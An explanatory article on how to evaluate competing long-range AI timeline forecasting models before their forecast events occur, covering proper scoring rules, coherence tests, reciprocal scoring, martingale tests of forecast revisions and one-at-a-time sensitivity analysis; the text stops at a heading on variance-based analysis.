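# How to judge competing long-range AI forecasting models before their outcomes are known

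## Why long-range AI forecasts cannot yet be scored

A long-range AI forecast estimates when AI will reach some distant level of ability, such as writing all the code at an AI company or doing every intellectual task that people now do for pay. Some forecasters choose a date by judgement alone. Others build a forecasting model, a set of equations or rules that turns stated assumptions into a probability distribution over the date. The numbers the modeller supplies, such as the growth rate of computing power, are the model's parameters. The equations connecting them are its structure, and the milestone the model is built to forecast is its main event.

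Since 2020 a few small teams have published long-range AI forecasting models, with central dates from 2027 to the early 2050s. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list such models among the things that now shape expectations and investment in AI. Normally, we would decide which model to trust by scoring its forecasts against what happened, but nobody can do that yet because none of the main events the models predict has happened.

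### Six models

The oldest of the six is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explained how it works in a May 2022 summary. Cotra compared the computation needed to train a "transformative model" with 2020 algorithms to the computation a developer could afford in each later year. She expressed both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody could measure the training requirement directly, so she made six estimates of it from biology. An estimate based on the computation a brain performs while growing up was about 10^28 FLOP and got 5% of the weight. An estimate based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history was about 10^41 FLOP and got 10%. Three estimates for neural networks with the brain's processing power, centred between 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP,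 got 65% in total. An estimate based on the size of the human genome got 10%, and the last 10% covered the chance that all six were too low.

To estimate when the computation would become affordable, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% only after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and called the numbers "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

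Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement and added a feedback loop. His Full Takeoff Model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

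The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Software and hardware improve with cumulative research spending. Davidson's fit to past data gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of that spending. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up research. Davidson's best guess is that, at 2020 efficiency, AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks takes 10^32 FLOP and AI able to do all of them takes 10^36.

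The main event to forecast is the first year in which AI could readily automate every cognitive task. Davidson's single best-guess run puts it in 2044, and the median of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters is 2043. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project introduced the newest of the six models, gives 2040 for Davidson's model. The difference may come from an option that Davidson describes separately, which lets an AI make up for less training by thinking for longer and brings his best guess forward by about five years. All three dates are also outdated. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data on computing power and algorithms moves the median of Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

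Epoch AI's GATE, published in March 2025, combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of automation across the economy. The AI Futures Project groups it with Davidson's model because GATE takes the training requirement from Biological Anchors, divides research into many tasks, and lets AI speed up progress as it takes over more of them. With its median parameters, GATE gives a date of 2034.

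METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, started from observed performance instead of the brain. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, counted by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours. The model is a steady doubling in calendar time. Getting from five hours to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the long-run pace, or 12 months at the four-month doubling that the AI Futures Project sees in recent data. The trend has no main event to forecast until somebody decides which horizon matters.

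The AI 2027 timelines model, published in April 2025 alongside a widely read scenario of the same name, mainly forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI as productive on its own as an AI company would be if each of its programmers matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's time horizon trend and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With median parameters, it gives September 2028 if horizons grow exponentially and January 2027 if they grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Outside critics soon disputed the superexponential curve.

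The AI Futures Model, published on 30 December 2025, replaced it. The new model still uses METR's trend to set how much effective compute the main event requires, but it also accounts for limits on the growth of computing power and staff, and for the difficulty of making further gains through research. It has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also replace the company's human researchers. This stage depends mostly on how fast AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The third follows AI as it improves itself up to superintelligence. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, which the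 project has since revised.

| Model | Published | What the date refers to | Central date as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | 2020 | A developer can afford to train a model with effects like the Industrial Revolution's | 2052, rounded to 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | June 2023 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 (many runs), 2044 (best guess) |
| GATE | March 2025 | "AGI", in the AI Futures Project's loose sense | 2034 |
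| METR's trend | 2025 | Nothing in particular: task length grows over time | None |
| AI 2027 timelines model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030, Lifland's parameters |

### The dates belong to different events

The dates in the last column of that table are for different events, so they don't form a scale from optimists to pessimists. Cotra's date is the year in which a purchase becomes affordable. Davidson's event is more demanding. AI must be able to do every cognitive task, there must be enough chips to run a copy for each person now doing one, and firms must be able to switch profitably within a year if they made it a priority, though none needs to have switched. The two coding milestones concern programming inside a single company.

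Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one: a capability exists somewhere, products and workplaces use it, and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

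Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Sempere sees some promise in combining the answers to several overlapping questions into an index, though this takes more work and still leaves notions such as "disempowering humanity" vague.

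Forecast dates for different milestones could in principle be converted to dates for a common event by adding the expected time between milestones, but that interval is itself a disputed forecast, and its uncertainty is about as large as the disagreement the conversion is meant to settle. Davidson's model gives a median of about three years between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with a tenth of runs under ten months and another tenth over twelve years. Lifland put 30% on less than a year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, and 60% on less than three years. An Automated Coder in 2031 and full cognitive automation in 2043 are therefore compatible, though unlikely on Lifland's numbers.

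### The model's date and the modeller's date

Even for one model and one event, "the forecast" can mean several things. A modeller can run the equations once with every parameter at its central value, run them thousands of times with random values and take the median, or adjust the result by judgement. For the AI 2027 model, the single runs gave January 2027 or September 2028. Lifland's own view was 2030, which he compared with a model output of December 2028.

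He made a similar adjustment to the newer model, from late 2030 to mid-2032. This was mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations he had not found yet, and for the chance that a shortage of training data would slow progress in a way the equations leave out. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, got about 2029 from the same equations with his own parameter settings. He kept that median, widened the range in both directions, and mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates. Davidson also adjusted his results, adding about ten percentage points to the chance that AI goes from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them within a year, to account for sudden jumps in ability. He otherwise lengthened the typical time for that transition by about 30% to account for delays in putting AI to use.

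These adjustments are sensible and openly disclosed, but they make it harder to know what an outcome would test. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2032, the equations with Lifland's parameters will have been somewhat early and Lifland's judgement about right. An outsider can rerun the equations but has no access to Kokotajlo's private information. Lifland says his old forecast of 2030 now looks better than the old model's 2028, but he was judging both against his new model, since no superhuman coder had appeared. The discussion below covers models and treats an author's overall judgement as a separate forecast.

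### How much one outcome could tell

When two models do forecast the same event and its outcome is known, they can be compared with a proper scoring rule, which scores a probability against an outcome in a way that rewards stating one's true belief. Some simple rules don't do this. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while stating 0% gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by misstating the belief. Squaring the distance fixes this, because stating 30% now gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while stating 0% still gives 0.30. In general, if the true belief is q and the stated probability is p, the expected squared penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is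 2(p − q), so it is lowest when p = q. This squared penalty is called the Brier score. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper.

The logarithmic rule leads to the likelihood ratio, the probability one model gave to an observation divided by the probability a rival gave to it. Suppose model A gave 30% to the main event arriving in 2028 and model B gave 10%. If it arrives in 2028, the ratio is 3 to 1 in A's favour. Someone who initially thought the two equally credible should now put 75% on A, while someone who thought B ten times as credible should still prefer B, by 10 to 3. If 2028 passes without the event, the ratio is 70 to 90, or 7 to 9, which slightly favours B.

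That is weak evidence about an event that may transform the world, and it cannot accumulate, because the main event happens only once, whereas a weather forecaster gets a new result every day. If A's 30% were exactly right, reaching expected odds of 20 to 1 in A's favour would take about twenty independent questions of the same kind. The event's arrival can rule out a model only if the model gave that date almost no probability.

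Most of the published distributions are far too wide for early outcomes to separate the models clearly. The medians of Cotra's Biological Anchors and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model are about a decade apart, but the probability that the forecast event happens by 2031 is 10% in Cotra's model and, interpolating between published percentiles, about 15% in Davidson's. If we ignore the difference between the events they forecast, an arrival by 2031 would favour Davidson's model by only about 1.5 to 1.

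Uneventful years can also mislead. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. The catastrophe takes fifty years to arrive on average, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. After thirty quiet years the likelihood ratio favours the 0% forecaster by about 1.8 to 1, but a single catastrophe then refutes the 0% forecast. Similarly, each year without the main event will slightly favour whichever AI model predicts a later date, even if the model with the earlier date is correct. Sempere adds that some questions resolve too late to be useful, and that the incentives are odd because a forecaster who wins a bet on unimaginable wealth gets a prize that the wealth has made nearly worthless.

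Older forecasts give only a limited idea of what to expect. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project nonetheless thinks the early forecasts based on computing power look good compared with what others were saying at the time. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines that found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts. On world affairs, Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. He also cites a later study in which experts forecasting slow-changing political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. But forecasters who predict little change can easily score well on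 slow-changing variables, and the AI models all predict a great deal of change.

### A field short of outside scrutiny

If we can't use outcomes to rank the models, we have to examine the models themselves. Sarma and colleagues find that this has mostly not happened, writing that "the influential models that shape expectations have not been independently stress-tested." Single teams or individuals typically build the models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Sarma and colleagues say this specifically of Cotra's and Davidson's models.

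The reviewers propose scrutinizing long-range AI forecasts as closely as climate models, intelligence forecasts and macroeconomic projections. Teams of critics would challenge the core assumptions and build scenarios in which the predictions fail, modellers would publish sensitivity analyses, and someone would compare the predictions with events as they happen. The reviewers also want competing models with different structures, a public record of each model's assumptions, and forecasting institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict.

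This verdict deserves some weight, but the RAND text is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of it while its human authors directed and checked the work. The word "systematically" also matters, because some piecemeal outside work exists. The RAND text cites a 2025 exercise in which an independent writer put updated trends into the compute-based models and got central dates around 2030, and it mentions thoughtful critiques of Biological Anchors. The AI 2027 model also drew detailed outside criticism. The safer reading is that criticism so far has depended on who happened to take an interest.

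The comparison with climate science is also limited, because AI forecasters have less to check their work against. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a Cold Takes blog post by Holden Karnofsky, recommends Biological Anchors as the best method available, but concedes that Cotra's approach has little history, while many experts have worked on climate models for decades. More people and more time would help with that. But climate modellers can also check their work against long temperature records, and economists get new output figures every quarter. AI forecasters have long records of some inputs, such as computing power, but none of the main events they are trying to predict. Sarma and colleagues themselves think AI forecasting is more like climate projection in its early days, or like preparing for pandemics, which are too rare to teach forecasters much.

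Seven kinds of evidence can support or weaken a model while the main event it forecasts is still in the future. Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability and that the probabilities are consistent with one another, so an event that requires the Automated Coder cannot be more probable than the Automated Coder itself. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the date moves when an assumption changes, which exposes a forecast that depends on one guess. Postdiction tests a model on past data, though its maker may have tuned it to those data beforehand. Near-term predictions are the same model's forecasts of quantities that anyone can check within months or a few years, such as next year's time horizon. In adversarial review, people who doubt the model or have no stake in it look for its faults. Transparency determines whether outsiders can run and change the model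 at all. Comparison across models shows whether they agree because of independent reasoning or because of shared inputs, such as METR's trend. A model could pass every one of these tests and still miss its date by decades. The history of climate science and macroeconomics is therefore relevant, because the outcomes in those fields did arrive and one can check whether models that had passed such tests went on to forecast better.

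## Coherence tests: scoring probabilities without an outcome

Coherence is the easiest of the seven tests to apply because it requires no data about AI. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over possible futures could produce all of them. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event happening and 60% to it not happening fails the test, because the two must add up to 100%. Anyone can spot this mistake long before the outcome is known.

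### Why some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI automates all the coding at some AI company by 2030, and a 40% chance that AI automates all the company's research by then. Research at an AI company includes coding, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed what is wrong with such a pair in two ways, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains why they are equivalent. The first uses bets. Each probability is the price at which the forecaster would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. An opponent can gain at least 20 cents whatever happens by selling the forecaster the research ticket for 40 cents and buying the coding ticket for 20 cents. If AI automates both, the two payouts cancel. If it automates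 only coding, the opponent collects another dollar, and if it automates neither, no ticket pays.

De Finetti's second way uses penalties. Add up the forecaster's Brier scores for the two events, and changing both probabilities to 30% lowers the total in every possible case:

| By 2030, AI has automated | Penalty for 20% coding, 40% research | Penalty for 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.18 |
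| Coding only | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that, for any set of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast can be replaced by a coherent one that gets a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent forecast in every outcome.

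A graph shows why, with the probability of coding on one axis and the probability of research on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts are exactly the points in the triangle they form. The forecast (0.2, 0.4) lies outside the triangle. Its Brier penalty is its squared distance from the corner that comes true. The nearest point in the triangle is (0.3, 0.3), which is closer to all three corners than the original forecast. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure that behaves in the same way. The distance to the nearest coherent point is also a natural measure of how incoherent a set of beliefs is, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the theorem this way.

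The theorem guarantees that a particular coherent forecast will beat the incoherent one, but most coherent forecasts have no such guarantee. If AI has automated neither coding nor research by 2030, the incoherent forecaster's penalty is 0.20, while a coherent forecaster who gave 90% to each event gets 1.62. The guaranteed gain can also be tiny, as in two of the three rows above. The theorem therefore gives forecasters a reason to fix their own incoherence, but whether an incoherent forecaster is likely to be a bad one is an empirical question.

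### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

Psychologists have studied coherence in people, mainly to find better ways of averaging expert opinions. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) and *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) both weight judges by how coherent their answers are. Each judge answers several logically related questions. The analyst replaces each judge's answers with the nearest coherent set and gives less weight to judges whose answers needed more correction.

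For example, suppose one judge gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, and another gives 30% and 70%. The first judge's corrected forecast is 60%, and the second judge's stays at 30%. A plain average of the corrected forecasts is 45%. If the second judge gets three times the weight, the average is 37.5%. Research on this method, using general-knowledge questions, US presidential elections and other forecasts, has found that more coherent judges tend to be more accurate and that weighting by coherence can improve the group's answer. The method doesn't need a record of past performance, which AI forecasters lack.

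Some of the link between coherence and accuracy probably comes from carelessness. Judges who misread questions will contradict themselves and be wrong. If so, the method should help most with a large, uneven crowd, and much less with a few teams who have each spent months on a model.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on AI systems. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. From these they built sets of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions and their conjunction. They put each question separately to forecasters based on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

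Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities in a simulated market. For an event with stated probability p and an opposite with stated probability q, it is

inconsistency = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

When p and q add up to 1, the bracket equals 1 and the measure is zero. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as their threshold for failing a check. For 60% and 60% it is about 0.04. The pairs 89% and 1% and 50% and 60% both miss 100% by ten points, but the measure is about 0.06 for the first pair. It is larger for the same gap near 0 and 1 because a few points matter more there.

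Each forecaster's inconsistency could then be compared with its Brier score. In the table below, a positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
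| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the best result from ten checks on one of two question sets, and it comes from a small group of forecasters, so the bottom row is a fairer guide. Part of the correlation in that row exists because stronger language models are better at most tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared the same Brier scores with error rates on a college-level exam unrelated to forecasting and got correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than those for the combined consistency measure. A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations a forecast lies from what a coherent simulation could produce, did clearly better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

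Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by forcing consistency. They asked GPT-4o-mini related versions of a question, replaced its answers with the nearest consistent set, and in some runs repeated the procedure up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. So consistency seems to result from good forecasting rather than cause it, and a forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

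All of these questions resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues suggest that the link also holds over longer horizons, and have published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Until those questions resolve, nobody will know whether coherence predicts accuracy over the years or decades that AI forecasts cover.

### Forecasting models pass almost automatically

The models described earlier would do very well on Paleka's checks even if their equations were faulty and their dates wrong. Each run of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model or the AI Futures Model produces one complete future, with a date for every milestone. The probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens, and shares always obey the rules of probability. For example, if research automation never comes before coding automation in any run, its probability by a given date can't be higher than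 coding automation's.

A weighted average of coherent forecasts is also coherent, because a weighted average of points inside the triangle is still inside the triangle. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to set the requirement for the Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, uplift and company revenue, and to combine the three distributions with weights, which keeps the combined forecast coherent.

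Modellers can make forecasts incoherent by adjusting a model's results by hand. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland explained that he had moved the model's Automated Coder date about a year and a half later and its AGI date about a year and a half earlier. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The adjusted medians, around 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for AGI, are still in the right order, but the adjustments cut the gap between them by three years, and larger ones could have put AGI first.

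Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, used a safer method. He thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He then reweighted the simulated runs to match and took the AGI forecast from them, with some changes to the time between the two milestones. The Automated Coder arrives no later than AGI in every run, so the published probability of AGI by a given date can't exceed that of an Automated Coder by the same date.

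### Two survey medians 69 years apart

Expert surveys have no simulation to keep their forecasts coherent. The 2023 survey's median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two milestones look nearly the same. If a machine is better than people at every task, it is hard to name an occupation it couldn't do.

Whether the gap is a contradiction depends on how respondents read the second question. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require economic deployment as well as capability. Some delay then makes sense, since firms take time to reorganise and people may prefer human teachers or priests. If full automation only requires that machines *could* do every job, the two dates should nearly coincide, and a 69-year gap can't be right. If the same people had answered both questions, and each had put the two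 dates within ten years of each other, the two medians would also be within ten years of each other.

Even the deployment reading does not easily explain the change since the previous survey. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years, so the gap shrank by 35 years in a single year. It is hard to think of anything researchers learned that year about how slowly economies adopt machines that would justify such a change. A simpler explanation is that many respondents had no settled view of the second date and gave an answer that the wording suggested.

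The survey also found a framing effect within a single definition, which is harder to explain away. Some questions asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Both describe the same curve, so to be consistent, someone who gives 2047 as the 50% year must also give a 50% probability by 2047. Yet according to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the estimates for one milestone by ten to fifteen years.

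Making the answers coherent means bringing them together, but the theorem doesn't determine the date. Moving both milestones to about the same date, whether around 2047, around 2116 or in between, would remove the contradiction. This makes it hard to judge a model by comparing its date with expert opinion, because a forecast of 2045 looks mainstream beside the 2047 median and very early beside the 2116 median.

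### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Coherence tests compare a forecaster's answers with one another, while reciprocal scoring compares them with other people's answers. Ezra Karger and others described reciprocal scoring in 2021 as a way to reward forecasts on questions that won't resolve in time. Each forecaster earns more for coming closer to a separate group's forecast. The calculation doesn't use the outcome, so the method can be applied to questions about 2100 as readily as to questions about next month.

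Ideally, this still rewards honest work. Forecasters who can't communicate with the other group, and who assume that its members are informed and trying hard, have no better way to predict its answer than to estimate the truth themselves. This only works if the groups have no easier way to agree, such as settling on a famous published date or a widely shared chart.

The main objection is that the method rewards consensus. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post on testing forecasting bots, discusses a similar method that scores a bot by its agreement with a crowd forecast, such as the one on Metaculus. Crowd forecasts are usually good, and the post estimates that a bot matching one perfectly would rank in the top 5% of individuals. But under this method, no bot could score better than the crowd, and a bot that copied the crowd's forecast would get a perfect score.

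Scoring forecasts against the crowd's probability penalises forecasters who disagree with the crowd, even when they have good reason to. Suppose the crowd gives an event 20%, and a forecaster has good reason to believe 60%. If the organisers apply the logarithmic rule as though the crowd were right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.2 × ln 0.6 + 0.8 × ln 0.4 = −0.84. Stating 20% gives −0.50, so the forecaster scores better by hiding what they know.

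This is a serious drawback for AI forecasts, because the crowd has been badly out of date before. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for AGI have moved from about fifty years away to about five. Reciprocal scoring would have marked down anyone who said five years while the crowd still said fifty. Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to get careful answers from a group, but it ranks models poorly when their value lies partly in how their forecasts differ from the crowd's.

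### Revisions nobody should be able to predict

A forecaster's probabilities should also fit together over time. If a forecaster gives an event 30% today but already knows that next month's figure will be 50%, the forecaster should move to 50% now. More generally, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to economic forecasts in 1987.

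The rule leads to tests that need no outcome. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a straight line that predicts the change in a belief from the belief's starting value:

change in belief = β₁ × prior belief + β₀ + error

A rational forecaster has β₁ = 0. If β₁ is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, so the forecaster is becoming entrenched. If β₁ is negative, beliefs tend to swing back, which suggests earlier overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to AI agents. It also uses a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls.

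For a yes-or-no event, measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. A rational forecaster's current probability, p₀, is the average of the values their later probability, p₁, might take. It follows that the average squared change, (p₁ − p₀)², should equal the average fall in uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁), because both equal the average of p₁² − p₀². A forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth for years without approaching 0 or 1 fails this test.

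The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median is then always about six and a half years away, so every uneventful year pushes it a year later. This predictable drift is rational because the forecaster also allowed for the milestone arriving in each of those years. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, uncertainty about the Automated Coder should shrink on average as data come in, but could easily grow if the date slips, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

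The rule also applies to the overall trend in AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all shifted to earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. It may support the dates now forecast, but it is no reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too, because anyone who expects that should already have adopted the earlier date.

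### The Automated Coder medians

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts of the same milestone, so the rule can be tried on them. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April medians, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August ones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | None |
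| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April post gives Lifland's starting point as early 2032 instead of mid-2032, which makes little difference here. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a third revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, forecasting that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone comes after the Automated Coder in their model, so to be coherent, their medians for the Automated Coder must be no later than the end of 2027. This is at least two years earlier than Lifland's August median.

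All three revisions went the same way, but that alone proves little, since three coin tosses land on the same side a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions also count as little more than one series, because the two work together and respond to the same news.

Turning one of the medians into a probability for a fixed date is more informative. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, which by straight-line interpolation is about 30% by January 2030. By August he gave it 50% by January 2030. His probability moved by 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, while his uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.25. A single revision of this size is unremarkable, because a rational forecaster could make the same one. Suppose a rational forecaster at 30% expects news that will move the figure to either 10% or 50%, with equal chances.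 The squared movement is 0.04 either way. The uncertainty falls to 0.09 in the first case and rises to 0.25 in the second, which is Lifland's case, so on average it falls by 0.04, equal to the squared movement, as the test requires.

The longer record is a little more troubling because the forecasts rarely changed direction. The AI Futures Project's January post lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians over several years. Kokotajlo's moved earlier four times between 2018 and December 2022, from roughly 2070 to 2027, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, to December 2030. His forecasts then moved earlier three times in 2026. If each move were equally likely to go either way, whatever the last one did, eleven moves would include two or fewer reversals about 5% of the time. Lifland's median fell in five steps from 2060 to 2031, rose in two steps to 2035, and then fell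 three times in 2026. The chance of two or fewer reversals in his ten moves is about 9%.

Forecasters who react only partly to news at first and adjust the rest of the way later would tend to revise in the same direction many times in a row. A reader who noticed this habit could have guessed the direction of the August revision from the April one. The evidence for this is weak, though, because some of the early medians were reconstructed from remarks about other questions, and one is for a "point of no return" instead of AGI. A median can also drift rationally, although uneventful years should push it later, and the 2026 revisions moved it earlier.

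Two other problems affect the whole series. First, the martingale rule assumes that the forecaster reasons correctly from the same model throughout. According to the AI Futures Project, changes to the modelling moved its forecasts more than new evidence did between April and December 2025, so those revisions largely corrected earlier mistakes. Second, since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Before that, the forecasters hadn't settled whether to assume this, though some already did. Part of the shift to earlier dates could therefore come from a change in what the date means. The test would be much more informative if every update included the probability of the same event by the same year, under the same assumptions.

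Even if every forecast passed these tests, the main disagreement would remain. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland gave it slightly more than 50%. Both forecasts are coherent and come from the same equations, with different parameters and adjustments. If the milestone arrives by then, Kokotajlo's Brier penalty will be 0.01 and Lifland's about 0.24. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo's will be 0.81 and Lifland's about 0.26. By the second half of the theorem of Predd and colleagues, each of two different coherent forecasts scores better under some outcome. A coherence test can therefore rule out an incoherent forecast but can't choose between these two. That choice depends on whose assumptions are closer to the truth.

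## Sensitivity analysis: which assumptions drive the date

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and no critic can check them all with equal care. Sensitivity analysis can find the ones that most affect the forecast date, and it helps to know these before asking whether Kokotajlo's or Lifland's numbers are better.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest method is to set every parameter to its central value, move one of them, and record the change in the date. A toy version of METR's trend shows how this works:

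months until the main event = doublings needed × months per doubling

Suppose AI can now complete five-hour tasks. The modeller doesn't know whether the main event needs 8 more doublings of task length (to about 1,300 hours) or 10 (to about 5,100 hours). They also don't know whether a doubling takes 4 months, as in recent data, or 7, as over the longer record.

| | 4 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
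|---|---|---|
| 8 doublings | 32 months | 56 months |
| 10 doublings | 40 months | 70 months |

How much each assumption seems to matter depends on where the modeller starts. From the top left, two extra doublings add 8 months and the slower pace adds 24, so the pace seems to matter three times as much. From the bottom right, removing the two doublings takes off 14 months and returning to the faster pace takes off 30, so the pace seems to matter only about twice as much.

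Changing one assumption at a time can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the main event arrives in 2030 unless spending on computing power stalls and algorithms also stop improving, in which case it arrives in 2060. A modeller who starts from the optimistic case will find that neither change alone moves the date, though together they delay it by thirty years.

### Variance-based analysis

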